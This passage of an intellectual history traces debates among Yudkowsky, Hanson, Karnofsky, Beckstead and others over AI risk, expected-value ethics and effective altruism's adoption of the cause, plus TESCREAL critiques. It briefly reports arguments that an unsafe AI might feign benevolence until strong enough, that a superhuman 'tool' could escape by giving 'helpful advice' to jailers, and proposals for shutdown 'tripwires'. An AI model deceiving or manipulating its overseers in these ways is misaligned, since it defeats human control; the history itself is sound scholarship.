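Yudkowsky answered that all the growth in Hanson's figures came from human brains that had hardly changed, so the figures could not be used to predict what would happen once the brains themselves improved. He preferred the example of human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain took the species from caves to skyscrapers. Each man had chosen past events that resembled the future he expected. Their underlying disagreement was over whether intelligence comes from a few deep insights that one team might find or from a mass of accumulated know-how too large for any one team to discover.

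Hanson and Yudkowsky's ethical views had little to do with their disagreement about AI risk. An egoist and a utilitarian who both accepted Hanson's forecast should worry less about a single machine with a faulty goal, since it would have thousands of rivals, and more about whether law and trade would keep protecting people. If they accepted Yudkowsky's forecast instead, both should want the first machine's goal to be right.

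### Multiplying lives

Yudkowsky's essays on ethics were about how much a given chance of catastrophe should matter. His main example, from "Circular Altruism" in January 2008 and also in *Feeling Moral*, is a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and taking a 90 per cent chance of saving 500, with a 10 per cent chance of saving nobody. Most people choose to save the 400. He thought this foolish, because the gamble saves 450 lives on average.

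He then described the same choice in terms of deaths. If 500 people are in danger, the first option means that 100 die for certain, and the second carries a 10 per cent chance that all 500 die, or 50 deaths on average. Put this way, most people prefer the gamble, so at least one of the two preferences must be a mistake.

In this sum, the five-hundredth life is worth as much as the first. One reader pointed out that this might not hold if the 500 were the last people on Earth. If humanity's continued existence has a value of its own, equal to *H* lives, the safe option is worth 400 + *H* and the gamble 450 + 0.9*H*, so the safe option is better whenever *H* is more than 500. In the case most like an AI catastrophe, then, someone who maximizes expected value can still prefer the safe option if they value humanity's survival enough, even though the gamble is better when only lives are counted.

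The more notorious case dates from October 2007. Yudkowsky asked whether it would be worse for one person to suffer fifty years of torture, or for 3^^^3 people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. That number is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, with 3^27 (about 7.6 trillion) levels. He held that the specks were worse.

His argument proceeds in small steps. Fifty years of torture for one person is surely better than slightly milder torture for a vast number of people. That is better than something slightly milder still for a vastly larger number, and so on until the harm is a speck of dust. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps, or deny that "worse than" carries over from step to step. Many readers rejected a step. They thought there was a threshold between harms that can destroy a life and harms that cannot, and that no quantity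 of the second kind adds up to the first. Another reader replied that people drive across town to save a modest sum, and so accept a tiny risk of death for a trivial benefit.

Yudkowsky defended his method in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008). He cited a study in which people gave far more towards treating one sick child than towards treating a group of eight, although both needed the same sum. He concluded that the brain does not multiply, and that when lives are at stake one should "shut up and multiply". The study is good evidence that people mishandle the number of victims. But the harm to each child was the same, so it is weak evidence about whether people are also mistaken when they refuse to add up dust specks until they equal torture.

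### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying probabilities by stakes has its own problem, which Yudkowsky himself described in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars. However small a probability you give the threat, the stranger can name a number of victims large enough to make paying look worthwhile. The EA Forum's page on the problem notes that it involves no infinities, unlike Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

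He described the problem using an idealised reasoner that gives simpler hypotheses higher probabilities. Under the best-known version of this rule, each extra binary digit in a hypothesis's description halves its probability, so a hypothesis that takes a thousand digits gets a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰¹. But a short formula can describe a huge number. An exponent tower of four 3s has about 3.6 trillion digits when written out, and dividing it by 10³⁰¹ removes only about 300 of them. Such a reasoner would therefore obey whichever absurd threat had the most victims.

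Yudkowsky had discussed a variant of the puzzle with three colleagues in 2006, and in *Pascal's Mugging* he said he had no satisfactory resolution. He was sure only that he did not want an AI to reason this way. Bostrom later turned the puzzle into a dialogue, also titled *Pascal's mugging*, in which Pascal hands over his wallet in return for magic the mugger promises to perform the next day.

Critics have often said that the case for working on AI risk is a mugging of this kind. Yudkowsky later answered that people concerned with existential risk should not argue from tiny probabilities at all. The 2008 chapter is consistent with that advice, since he thought sharp jumps in intelligence more likely than not. His 2000 comparison with the Red Cross is harder to defend because it relied on a tiny share of the credit for saving everyone.

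### More than happiness, and rules for humans

Classical utilitarians, such as Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick, held that happiness is the only thing good in itself and that the right act produces the most of it. Yudkowsky agreed with them that two separate harms are exactly twice as bad as one, and that a 50 per cent chance of something bad counts half as much as the certainty of it. He was less sure that good consequences alone determine which acts are right, and he denied that virtuous acts always maximise something. He called himself a utilitarian, at least in cases where the task mattered overwhelmingly more than how he felt about it.

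He also thought that people value many things besides happiness. He wanted people to compose music, rather than leave it to algorithms without feelings, so that somebody had the joy of composing it. In a series of essays on what would make a future worth living, he argued that a life of video games would fall short because nothing in a game has lasting consequences, according to LessWrong's *2009 articles summaries*. In January 2009 he concluded that a future whose machines had not inherited human values in detail would contain "almost nothing of worth". Losing a single value could be enough to cause this. For example, a machine that understood everything we want except our dislike of boredom might replay one excellent moment for ever.

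What counts as a catastrophe depends on one's ethical views. Suppose a superintelligence replaced humanity with a vast number of simple minds in constant bliss. A classical utilitarian should welcome this, provided the total happiness was greater than people would have had. Yudkowsky would have called it a disaster, and so would a person who simply did not want to die.

In his October 2008 essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)", Yudkowsky argued that evolution shaped people to seize power while sincerely believing that they do so for the good of the tribe. If someone concludes that doing something terrible would benefit everyone, the conclusion itself is a sign that his brain has misled him. Suppose people who think that killing one innocent person will save five are right only one time in ten. On average, each killing would save half a person, so they should refuse even when they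 are convinced. Yudkowsky similarly thought that a government with any legal loophole for torture would "drive a truck through that loophole".

The rule is absolute in practice, but the reason for it is consequentialist: things go very badly when people break it. He allowed that a mind without this human weakness might not need the rule. In 1999 he had planned for his small team to help a machine secretly disarm every government, the kind of plan people should distrust under the rule.

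### Cryonics and death

Besides the arithmetic, Yudkowsky still had a personal interest in survival. His younger brother Yehuda had died in 2004, aged nineteen. In a memorial that year, Yudkowsky recalled that he used to boast that he would still have four living grandparents when the last star in the galaxy burned out. He still had all four, but he did not think he would say it again. He wrote that no one should accept such deaths as natural, and asked readers to support either the Singularity Institute or research on ageing.

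In December 2008, during his debate with Robin Hanson about AI takeoff, Eliezer Yudkowsky published "You Only Live Twice", an appeal to sign up for cryonics. He began by saying that he and Hanson might disagree about how fast an AI could improve itself, but agreed that patients are not really dead when doctors and the law give up on them. Both men had signed up. A frozen person needs civilisation to last until somebody can revive them, so each had a selfish reason to care about catastrophes that might happen long after his legal death.

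These essays are closer in tone to the Extropian list than to "Astronomical Waste" because they are about particular people Yudkowsky wanted to keep alive. But Den Otter had wanted survival for himself, while Yudkowsky spent most of "You Only Live Twice" urging strangers to save themselves. He also argued for saving strangers in a 2007 essay on philanthropy, writing that we have a duty "to maximize, not satisfice" when lives are at stake, so that someone who has already saved one child has just as much reason to save the next.

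### What readers believed

Scott Alexander ran the first surveys of LessWrong's readers, in 2009 and 2011. Fewer than 200 people answered the first and nearly 1,100 the second. In 2011, before effective altruism was well known by that name, about three in five respondents chose consequentialism as their moral view. Far fewer chose virtue ethics, which starts from good character, or deontology, which starts from duties and rules. Respondents were self-selected, and regular readers were probably more likely to reply than casual ones.

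The answers are much weaker evidence of why anyone feared AI. By 2011 readers had been following Yudkowsky's essays for years, so he may have attracted consequentialists or made readers into them. People with very different reasons could also choose the label, including someone who counted only people now alive, someone who counted everyone who might ever live, and even an egoist who judged acts by their outcomes for himself. To tell these reasons apart, a survey would have to ask about cases where they conflict, such as whether readers would give up some of their own chance of survival to make humanity's long future safer.

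## How effective altruism took up AI risk, 2009 to 2016

When LessWrong opened in early 2009, the Singularity Institute had been seeking donations for nearly nine years. GiveWell was two years old and focused on charities for poor people, and Giving What We Can had not yet launched. The first large donors to AI risk work therefore came from outside GiveWell and Giving What We Can.

### Thiel and Tallinn

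Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, was the Institute's best-known early backer. In 2006 he offered to match $100,000 in donations. In 2009 he joined Yudkowsky on a panel at the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference. The moderator asked when each of them had first wanted to change the world. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that Thiel had known from a young age that he wanted to be an entrepreneur, and that once he heard about the Singularity it seemed natural to help "save the world". In the Institute's summer 2011 fundraising appeal he talked more like an investor, asking where a small amount of money could make a big difference and calling the Institute "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy".

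Thiel also hoped to live a long time. He funded research on ageing by Aubrey de Grey, who sat on the same panel, and in an essay of April 2009 he wrote that he opposed "the ideology of the inevitability of the death of every individual". That hope would give anyone den Otter's reasons to care how the Singularity turned out, but Thiel did not mention his own survival in either of his remarks about the Institute.

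Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, became a donor after reading Yudkowsky's essays. He explained his support in a conversation with GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky about what the Institute had achieved (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). He quoted a Google researcher, Moshe Looks, who had told AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Tallinn wanted more research on safety tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut a machine down if it began to behave unexpectedly. He admitted that such tools were hard to value because nobody knew how long it would be before anyone needed them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

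### Salamon's estimate

Anna Salamon, a researcher the Institute had recently hired, was already recruiting people one at a time. Katja Grace, who now studies AI forecasts, recalls in *Will AI end everything* that she met Salamon in 2008, on her first day in America, and that Salamon thought Grace should stop what she was doing and work on AI risk.

Salamon gave both the opening and the closing talk at the 2009 Summit. Salamon, in *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, argued that an intelligence explosion might be sudden, that an uncontrolled one would kill everyone, and that a controlled one could save us. She came to the stakes only near the end, when she mentioned 6.7 billion lives and "all potential progeny". In the closing talk she tried to work out what an hour or a dollar spent on the problem was worth. A LessWrong reader recorded her inputs in *Back of the envelope calculations around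 the singularity*:

- an 80 per cent chance that people eventually build AI, if nothing else kills them first;
- an 80 per cent chance that AI without safeguards kills us;
- a 40 per cent chance that people manage to create safeguards;
- a 30 per cent chance that current work makes the difference.

These multiply to 7.7 per cent, which she gave as 7. Seven per cent of seven billion people is about 490 million lives. She divided this by the effort required and told the audience that either half a day of work or $100 would save something like 800 lives. She must therefore have assumed that the whole job would take about $60 million, or some 1,200 years of one person's working time.

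The New Atlantis (2009) also covered this talk, and its reporter guessed that 7 per cent was the chance of the world ending. On Salamon's inputs, 7 per cent was the chance that work already under way would prevent that outcome, and the chance of it happening without safeguards was 64 per cent. The reporter found the estimate silly and the talk an anticlimax.

Salamon warned the audience not to trust the calculation too much, but she also said that the bargain seemed robust and that a slower takeoff might make it only ten times worse. Critics later quoted her as promising eight lives for every dollar given to the Institute. This was not quite fair, because her estimate was for work on AI risk in general, although she did end by urging people to fund the Institute. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute from 2011, said he definitely disagreed about the robustness. Salamon then said she would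 no longer call any particular calculation robust, and that her estimate had fallen but was still high.

Most objections to Salamon's inputs would still leave the work a bargain, so a reader who rejects her conclusion has to object to her method. If each of the four probabilities is half her estimate, the total falls by a factor of sixteen, and $100 still saves 50 lives, at $2 each. In 2009 GiveWell expected VillageReach, its top-rated charity, to save lives for under $1,000 each.

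A later LessWrong post, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, shows how little discipline the method imposed. It assumed that AI carried a 10 per cent risk, and that a hundred good papers at $100,000 each would win over the 30 per cent of researchers who did not take safety seriously. Each dollar would then cut the risk by three in a billion. The post gave the result as a little over two lives per dollar, though three billionths of seven billion people is 21. The mistake hardly mattered, because even the lower figure was large enough to make the writer "instantly suspicious of the model".

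Salamon multiplied by the number of people then alive, as Yudkowsky had in his Red Cross comparison of 2000. "Astronomical Waste" had been in print for six years, and she could have made her total vastly larger by counting the "progeny" she had mentioned in her opening talk, but with these inputs she did not need to.

The next year, the Institute set out its case in writing without the calculation. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, relied on a forecast instead. Besides Yudkowsky's point that a powerful AI might have other uses for what people need to survive, they argued that an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough to stop pretending. They did not claim to know when AI would arrive, but given the stakes, they thought it best to allow for its arrival within a few decades. They recommended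 work whose benefits would compound, such as research on machines that keep stable goals while rewriting themselves. The paper was more modest than the donor appeals of 2002. It gave no figure for lives saved and no count of future people, and it invited readers to send in cost-benefit analyses.

### Supporters of the Institute approach GiveWell

By June 2010, people had asked GiveWell several times what it thought of the Institute. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but he did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

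In the comments that August, Paul Crowley asked whether, for those who value total utility, any charity helping people now alive could match one that reduced existential risk even slightly. Karnofsky agreed that, taken literally, none could. But he saw "an enormous gulf" between that claim and the conclusion that donors should support existential risk charities, because he had not heard of a project that he expected to have any real effect on human survival. It also bothered him that the arguments sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposals or the staff.

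Nick Beckstead, then a philosophy student at Rutgers University, replied that small probabilities were not the problem. One vote in an American swing state has about a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet people don't consider voters victims of Pascal's mugging, Yudkowsky's puzzle about a stranger who makes huge threats. An effort with the same chance of cutting existential risk by one percentage point would cut the risk by one in a billion on average. Beckstead believed a lifetime of effective donations could do that much.

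Beckstead's figure of one billionth is high enough to answer the charge of mugging, but not to beat GiveWell's charities if only present lives count. One billionth of seven billion people is seven people, while a donor who gave those charities $5,000 a year for forty years could save more than 200, at under $1,000 each. With the ten trillion future lives supposed earlier for illustration, one billionth comes to 10,000 people, and Beckstead's donor should choose existential risk. Salamon thought the work was so cheap that she did not need to count future generations, but anyone using Beckstead's more cautious figure had to.

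Karnofsky answered that he too would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths, if he were confident of the numbers. But he could not comfortably put the Institute's chance of success above any threshold, and he suspected that the human brain cannot assign a low enough probability to a vague story. Beckstead thought one could still be sure that a probability was at least, for example, one in a million without being able to say exactly what it was, and he added that ignoring the risk was also a choice.

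Others asked for better evidence that AI should take priority over other dangers. In *Other Existential Risks* (2010), a LessWrong contributor complained that the Institute had published no numerical comparison of AI with nuclear war or other threats. A commenter called Carl, almost certainly the Institute's Carl Shulman, pointed out that most existential risks attract money because smaller disasters of the same kind are also a concern. Governments study engineered diseases because an ordinary outbreak could kill many people, and this work also gives some protection against one that could kill everyone. AI had few such smaller disasters, so it received little attention. Effective altruists later used this kind of reasoning, that extra effort does the most good on the most neglected problems, to choose among causes of every sort.

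### Why Karnofsky distrusted the sums

Oxford's effective altruists came to quantitative reasoning about charity independently of the Institute. In 2010 Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, who later took the surname MacAskill, defended a deworming charity by calculating its cost-effectiveness. Published estimates put the cost of a year of healthy life through deworming at $3.40, and the charity spent 74 per cent of its money on programmes of that kind. Even if it wasted the rest, a healthy year would cost only $4.60.

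Karnofsky thought this was the same mistake people made when they told him that "any imaginable probability of success" justified giving to charities working to prevent extinction. He explained the mistake in August 2011 in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. His simplest example was a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and another with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people trust the second more. A beer-rating website handled such cases by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

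He wanted a similar correction for charities. You begin with a prior, which is your view of how much good an action usually does before you see the estimate. Suppose that the average is zero and that actions typically differ from it by about 1 unit. Someone then tells you that an action is worth *X*, but the typical error of that estimate is also *X*. If both follow a bell curve, you average the prior and the estimate, weighting each by one divided by the square of its spread. The result is *X*/(*X*² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 only 0.001, so the more extravagant the claim, the less it should move you. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics at GiveWell's request.

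This answers the mugger, but only because Karnofsky assumed that the error grows as fast as the claim. If the typical error stayed at 1, a claim of 1,000 would still be worth 500. He also assumed that actions a thousand times better than usual practically never happen. Someone impressed by the eradication of smallpox might think such actions are rare but do happen, and would discount large claims less. Karnofsky said he trusted his intuitions more than the formula, and would probably keep his objection even if the formula turned out to be flawed.

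None of this concerns the worth of future people. The correction applies equally to a charity that claims to save a million children tomorrow.

### The critique of 2012

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) shifted his focus from the method to the organisation. He published the piece on LessWrong, a forum closely associated with the Institute.

One of Karnofsky's arguments was that the Institute's plan could make matters worse. Even if a team proved to its own satisfaction that a machine had a Friendly goal before switching it on, he expected the proof, or the idea of Friendliness behind it, to contain a mistake, and any mistake might be fatal. He thought a "tool" AI would be safer. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. A tool AI could be far cleverer than people without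 acting on its own conclusions, and he complained that the Institute had neglected the distinction between tools and agents.

In his reply that June, Yudkowsky argued that a driver can judge a route because roads are simple, but nobody could check a plan for curing cancer that depended on thousands of steps beyond human understanding. To be useful, he added, the machine would also have to predict how people would respond to what it displayed, and choose what to display accordingly. Vinge's prisoner had escaped by giving "helpful advice" to jailers who acted on it. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed mainly about how much of a superhuman machine's output people could verify, and neither could settle the question by argument.

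Karnofsky also doubted that the Institute was competent. When he interviewed its staff in 2011 and asked them to list everything they were doing, they began with a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet and nutrition (Karnofsky 2011). They also implied that the Institute had no room for more funding. Its representatives later said that it did have room, but showed no interest in specifying how they would use the money.

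Karnofsky rejected the claim that even a small chance of the Institute being right was reason enough to support it. He noted that the Institute's own representatives did not believe this, and said people should support it only if its arguments were strong and it worked effectively.

LessWrong's readers received the critique well. One, in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, called it excellent and proposed a separate discussion for each objection. Muehlhauser, who had seen a draft, said the complaints were either correct, especially those about the Institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. In a comment on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that the Institute was undergoing comprehensive changes. Karnofsky counted this response in the Institute's favour.

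### Shulman, Beckstead and the Oxford organisations

Meanwhile, the expected-value case was reaching effective altruists through friendlier contacts. Toby Ord had written a paper with Bostrom in 2006, three years before he launched Giving What We Can in Oxford, where Bostrom also worked. The Institute approached effective altruists itself in 2011, when it announced in *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* that it would publish the case for reducing existential risk as the best form of philanthropy.

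Shulman did more than anyone to carry the argument from one group to the other. The *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists his posts on Overcoming Bias from December 2006 and his papers for the Institute in 2009 and 2010. In November 2011 he published "High Impact Science" for 80,000 Hours, and early in 2012 he directed its research on careers. That year he also wrote a paper with Bostrom. In August 2013 he took part in a long conversation with Karnofsky and Beckstead about the indirect effects of charity, and in September he advised GiveWell on global catastrophic risks. Much of his writing for effective altruists was on other subjects, including start-up salaries, malaria and the chance of becoming prime minister. He examined these by the same method he used for AI, which probably made his views on AI harder to dismiss as a hobby.

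Beckstead supplied the philosophy. He had helped to start an American chapter of Giving What We Can, and in 2013 he completed his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. The core of it is short:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or even trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. If that is so, what matters most is to do what is best for the path along which our descendants develop.

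The second step needs the most defence because it relies on much the same assumptions as "Astronomical Waste". Beckstead therefore spent much of the thesis arguing against person-affecting views.

Beckstead's conclusion is broader than Bostrom's. Bostrom told utilitarians to put reducing existential risk first, but Beckstead's third step also covers any lasting improvement in how civilisation develops. A person could accept all three steps and work on education, economic growth or international cooperation. The case for working on AI also requires that machines may soon fix civilisation's path permanently, and that people can do something about it now.

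Effective altruists already chose among unrelated causes by comparing them on one scale. Once they accepted Beckstead's premises, this method implied that they should drop global health too if another cause shaped the future more. In November 2013, Beckstead and Shulman published "A Long-run Perspective on Strategic Cause Selection and Philanthropy". Beckstead was by then working at Bostrom's institute, and he later joined Karnofsky's staff.

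### Matthews's objection

In August 2015 Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist sympathetic to effective altruism, attended the movement's conference at Google's headquarters and came away worried. He had expected talk of malaria and found people preoccupied with AI. Attendees told him that the number of possible future lives made the work worthwhile however small the chance of success. Matthews replied that nobody can tell whether a $1,000 gift reduces the risk by a number with sixteen zeros after the decimal point or one with more than sixty, and that the calculation depends on which it is.

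He also thought the argument was convenient for the people making it. "The computer science majors", he wrote, had convinced one another that saving the world meant doing computer science. He added that more AI research might even bring the catastrophe nearer.

On his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander answered that anyone who gives such a tiny probability is claiming enormous confidence. He cited an experiment in which people estimated how many numbers were in the Boston phone book, giving a range they thought had a 98 per cent chance of being right. They were wrong 40 per cent of the time. Alexander argued that people who err this badly about a phone book should not claim to predict the future of AI with one-in-a-million precision.

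Alexander's reply is strongest against someone who is almost certain that AI is harmless. Matthews's numbers were about the effect of a gift, which can be tiny even if the danger is large. But the effect need not be as tiny as he suggested. If $10 billion could remove one percentage point of risk, and every dollar counted equally, $1,000 would cut the risk by one in a billion, a decimal with eight zeros after the point. Beckstead had given the same figure for a lifetime of donations.

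The charge of self-interest has some force against Yudkowsky, who wanted to build AI long before he wanted to make it safe. It does not fit the people who brought the cause into effective altruism, because Beckstead was a philosopher and Karnofsky had worked at a hedge fund.

Matthews was also wrong to assume that people worried about AI must count the unborn equally with the living. But if they ignore future generations, the case for spending on AI risk depends heavily on the forecast, as two later estimates show. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* sets the extinction risk at 1 per cent for the whole century and supposes that $1 billion a year would remove a hundredth of it. It estimates a mean cost of $9,200 for each year of life saved, or about $300,000 for a person with 32.5 years left, which is far less cost-effective than the best health charities. The economist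 Charles Jones considered a 1 per cent risk of death from AI within two decades. American officials value a life at about $10 million, so Jones (2025) estimated that avoiding this risk would be worth $100,000 to each person, and that spending 5 per cent of national income on it every year could be justified if the spending worked.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

By 2016 Karnofsky ran the Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell and advised the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, on giving away their fortune. That May he estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within twenty years. In September he wrote publicly about three issues on which he had changed his mind.

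In 2016 Holden Karnofsky wrote that he had changed his mind on three issues. The first was the danger of AI. In 2012 he had guessed that experts had good reasons for not worrying but did not bother to explain them, and he thought the difference between tools and agents was probably one of those reasons. After getting to know AI researchers and watching how they received Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and a January 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, he concluded that they had no such reasons. Second, he had come to think better of the effective altruists and rationalists, partly because they had seen the importance of AI before he did. Third, he now put less weight on measurable results and quick feedback when judging a project.

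Karnofsky had therefore changed his view of a fact, of some people's judgement, and of what counts as good evidence. He did not report a new view about the value of future people, and his earlier comments suggest that he had not needed one. In August 2010 he had written that he definitely valued future generations, and that cutting the odds of a planet-wide catastrophe by 1 per cent deserved a lot of investment. But he never fully accepted the argument from future lives. In *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky* (2014), the three discussed whether to concentrate on existential risks or on global catastrophes in general, including those that leave survivors. Karnofsky preferred the wider category and doubted that there was a sharp distinction, whereas Parfit had seen the largest difference between catastrophes that leave survivors and those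 that leave none. In December 2016 Karnofsky explained that Open Philanthropy would divide its money among several moral outlooks.

He had a large budget to defend when he gave this public account, but it is more believable because he admits in it that people he had criticised were right about the main point. He did not withdraw all his criticism. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave the Institute $500,000 while stating strong reservations about its research, and gave more than $5 million to a new centre at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

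Many ordinary members followed a similar path. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists by the research group Rethink Priorities, about two in five respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining. More than half of these had moved away from global poverty, and more than half had moved towards the long-term future, a category that includes AI. The survey does not show whether forecasts or moral arguments caused these changes, and it does not include people who had left the movement. Donations changed more slowly than opinions. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff*, told a London conference that AI risk was still a fairly small part of what effective altruists worked on and received only a small portion of their donations.

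## Critics and defenders on what this history shows, 2022 to 2026

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation from 2023, she recalls talking more than ten years earlier to someone who had been to an effective altruism conference. This person told her that even a minuscule chance of a machine wiping us out mattered more than anything else, because so many people might live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous, but she could ignore the people who feared superhuman machines because they were on the fringe of her field. Later they came to fund companies such as Anthropic, and she asked Emile Torres, a philosopher who had worked among them for years, to help her write about their ideas.

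Critics say that the fear of AI catastrophe grew out of a movement that wanted superhuman machines all along. Defenders say that people can share the fear without sharing the movement's other views.

### One bundle or seven movements

While writing their paper, Gebru and Torres kept having to explain that the same person belonged to several movements at once. So Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL, for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means Ben Goertzel's hope that people will merge with machines and remake the universe, and rationalism means the community around LessWrong. Torres explained the idea to general readers in a 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

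Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises the case for treating the seven movements as one. They all have roots in transhumanism, and many people belong to several of them. Their members expect technology to bring either paradise or apocalypse. Gebru and Torres find that all seven share the attitudes to race and intelligence of the early eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. The movements also have rich backers, including Thiel, Tallinn and Elon Musk.

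The bundle helps explain why the people most afraid of superhuman AI have so much in common with the people most eager to build it. Yudkowsky wants to stop the research. The investor Marc Andreessen calls developing AI a moral obligation, and for a while he described himself on Twitter as a "TESCREAList". Torres argues that the two sides want nearly the same future in space and differ mainly about the odds of dying before reaching it. Tallinn has funded both sides, paying for safety research and investing early in DeepMind.

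The bundle's membership is less clear. In the same article, Torres defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the seven ideologies and, later, as anyone "linked to more than one" of them. Under the looser definition, someone who reads LessWrong and donates to buy malaria nets would qualify. Torres has since said that a TESCREAList must want to create posthumans, which rules out most people like that.

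Even under the strict definition, we can't tell from membership why someone fears AI. Den Otter and Yudkowsky were both transhumanists on the same mailing list in March 1999 and expected much the same machines, but den Otter wanted to save himself and Yudkowsky wanted to serve an ultimate good. Membership lists, shared offices and grant records show who could have influenced whom, but to learn about motives, a historian needs letters and posts in which people say what they would give up, and for whom.

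The link to eugenics has a similar limit. It runs through Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. It may help explain why Bostrom worried in a 2002 paper that less intelligent people might have more children. It can't explain the fear of machines, because Butler published his letter in 1863, twenty years before Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics". Gebru and Torres mostly ask instead why companies are racing to build a machine with general intelligence. Their evidence is better suited to that question, and they grant that many people who work on such machines do not hold these views.

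*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) describes a smaller cluster, the "techno-utopian complex", made up of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. The acronym TESCREAL leaves out total utilitarianism, the ethical theory that makes future lives count for so much. Torres told Gebru that transhumanists, effective altruists and even longtermists need not be utilitarians, though many are. If so, the seven movements agree more on what future they want than on why they want it.

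### The Trojan horse

Gleiberman's account of effective altruism as a Trojan horse for transhumanism goes further, because it is about intentions. It has four steps.

1. By the late 1990s, transhumanists had a reputation as cranks and libertarians, which kept academics and governments from taking them seriously.
2. They began to present their technologies as humanitarian, first by promising cures and then by promising safety.
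3. Effective altruists drew in donors with malaria nets, then told them that future people needed help even more.
4. The money spent on "safety" pays for much of the same technology the transhumanists wanted from the start.

For the second step, Gleiberman cites the Singularity Institute's 2002 donor appeals and a similar 2006 appeal by Aubrey de Grey, who argued that curing ageing would save more lives than feeding the starving. She uses "inoculation" to mean admitting a weakness early so that critics can do less damage with it. For the fourth step, she notes that Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and more than $8 million to research on ageing. OpenAI's ChatGPT later set off a race to build larger models.

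She also collects remarks showing what some leaders want in the long run. Bostrom told the Washington Post in 2015 that "it would be a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed". In 2018 Nate Soares, who ran the renamed Singularity Institute, wrote that never building such a machine would be "a tragedy comparable (on an astronomical scale) to AGI wiping us out".

These remarks are good evidence because people who fear AI for different reasons would judge the same future differently. Suppose nobody ever builds a superhuman machine, and people live happily for millions of years with today's technology. Someone who fears for their own life or their children's, or who wants humanity to continue, has lost nothing. Only a person who hopes for a much larger or posthuman future would call this a tragedy, and Soares and Bostrom both did. Gleiberman is therefore right about what they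 ultimately want, but a plan described to the Washington Post is unlikely to be a secret one.

The dates are a problem for the second step. Gleiberman relies on Hughes's 2002 strategy paper, which advised transhumanists to stress safety. But Yudkowsky had released an early version of *Creating Friendly AI* in April 2001, the same month Bostrom presented his paper on existential risks. Still, Hughes may only have written down what others had already decided, because Bostrom had been keeping his distance from the Extropians since the late 1990s. In 2004, however, the Institute sent its promise to wait for proof of safety to the SL4 list, whose members hardly needed to be won over to the Singularity.

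A bigger problem is that inoculation can explain too much. If enthusiasm for AI and fear of it both count as signs that a person is promoting it, nothing anyone says could count against the theory. A fair test has to look for cases where a promoter and a sincerely frightened person would act differently. For example, Yudkowsky has asked governments to shut down AI research, which a promoter would not do. He still hopes, however, that someone will build a superintelligence once people know how to make it safe.

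Warnings about AI also do not always win people over. In 2022 MacAskill, replying to Scott Alexander on the *Effective Altruism Forum*, wrote that many people hated the idea of AI risk and saw it as an obsession of tech enthusiasts or a doomsday cult. When researchers asked the public how much governments should prepare for about ten dangers, AI came last. MacAskill thought that most existential risk came from AI, yet AI takeover filled only a small part of his book *What We Owe the Future*. A movement using AI safety to make itself respectable would hardly have kept the subject in the background.

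MacAskill's choice does support another of Gleiberman's claims, that newcomers and insiders hear different things. Torres reports a stronger example in Truthdig. According to a former effective altruist writing in Vox, the movement's leaders tested a scoring system that gave members points for work on long-term causes such as AI safety and deducted points for work on global poverty. This shows that some leaders preferred long-term causes by the time of the test, but Gleiberman needs to show that they did so from the beginning and used poverty as a "stepping stone".

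Many members moved from global poverty to long-term causes, but this could have happened either because the founders planned it or because they and their followers found the argument for long-term causes convincing. Planning papers from 2009 to 2012 could show which explanation is correct. Gleiberman would be right if the founders of Giving What We Can wrote to one another that malaria would bring people in and AI would come later, and wrong if their letters show them agonising over whether to give up on malaria. Karnofsky already fits her account badly, because he spent years publicly refusing to recommend the Institute to donors.

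### Longtermism before effective altruism

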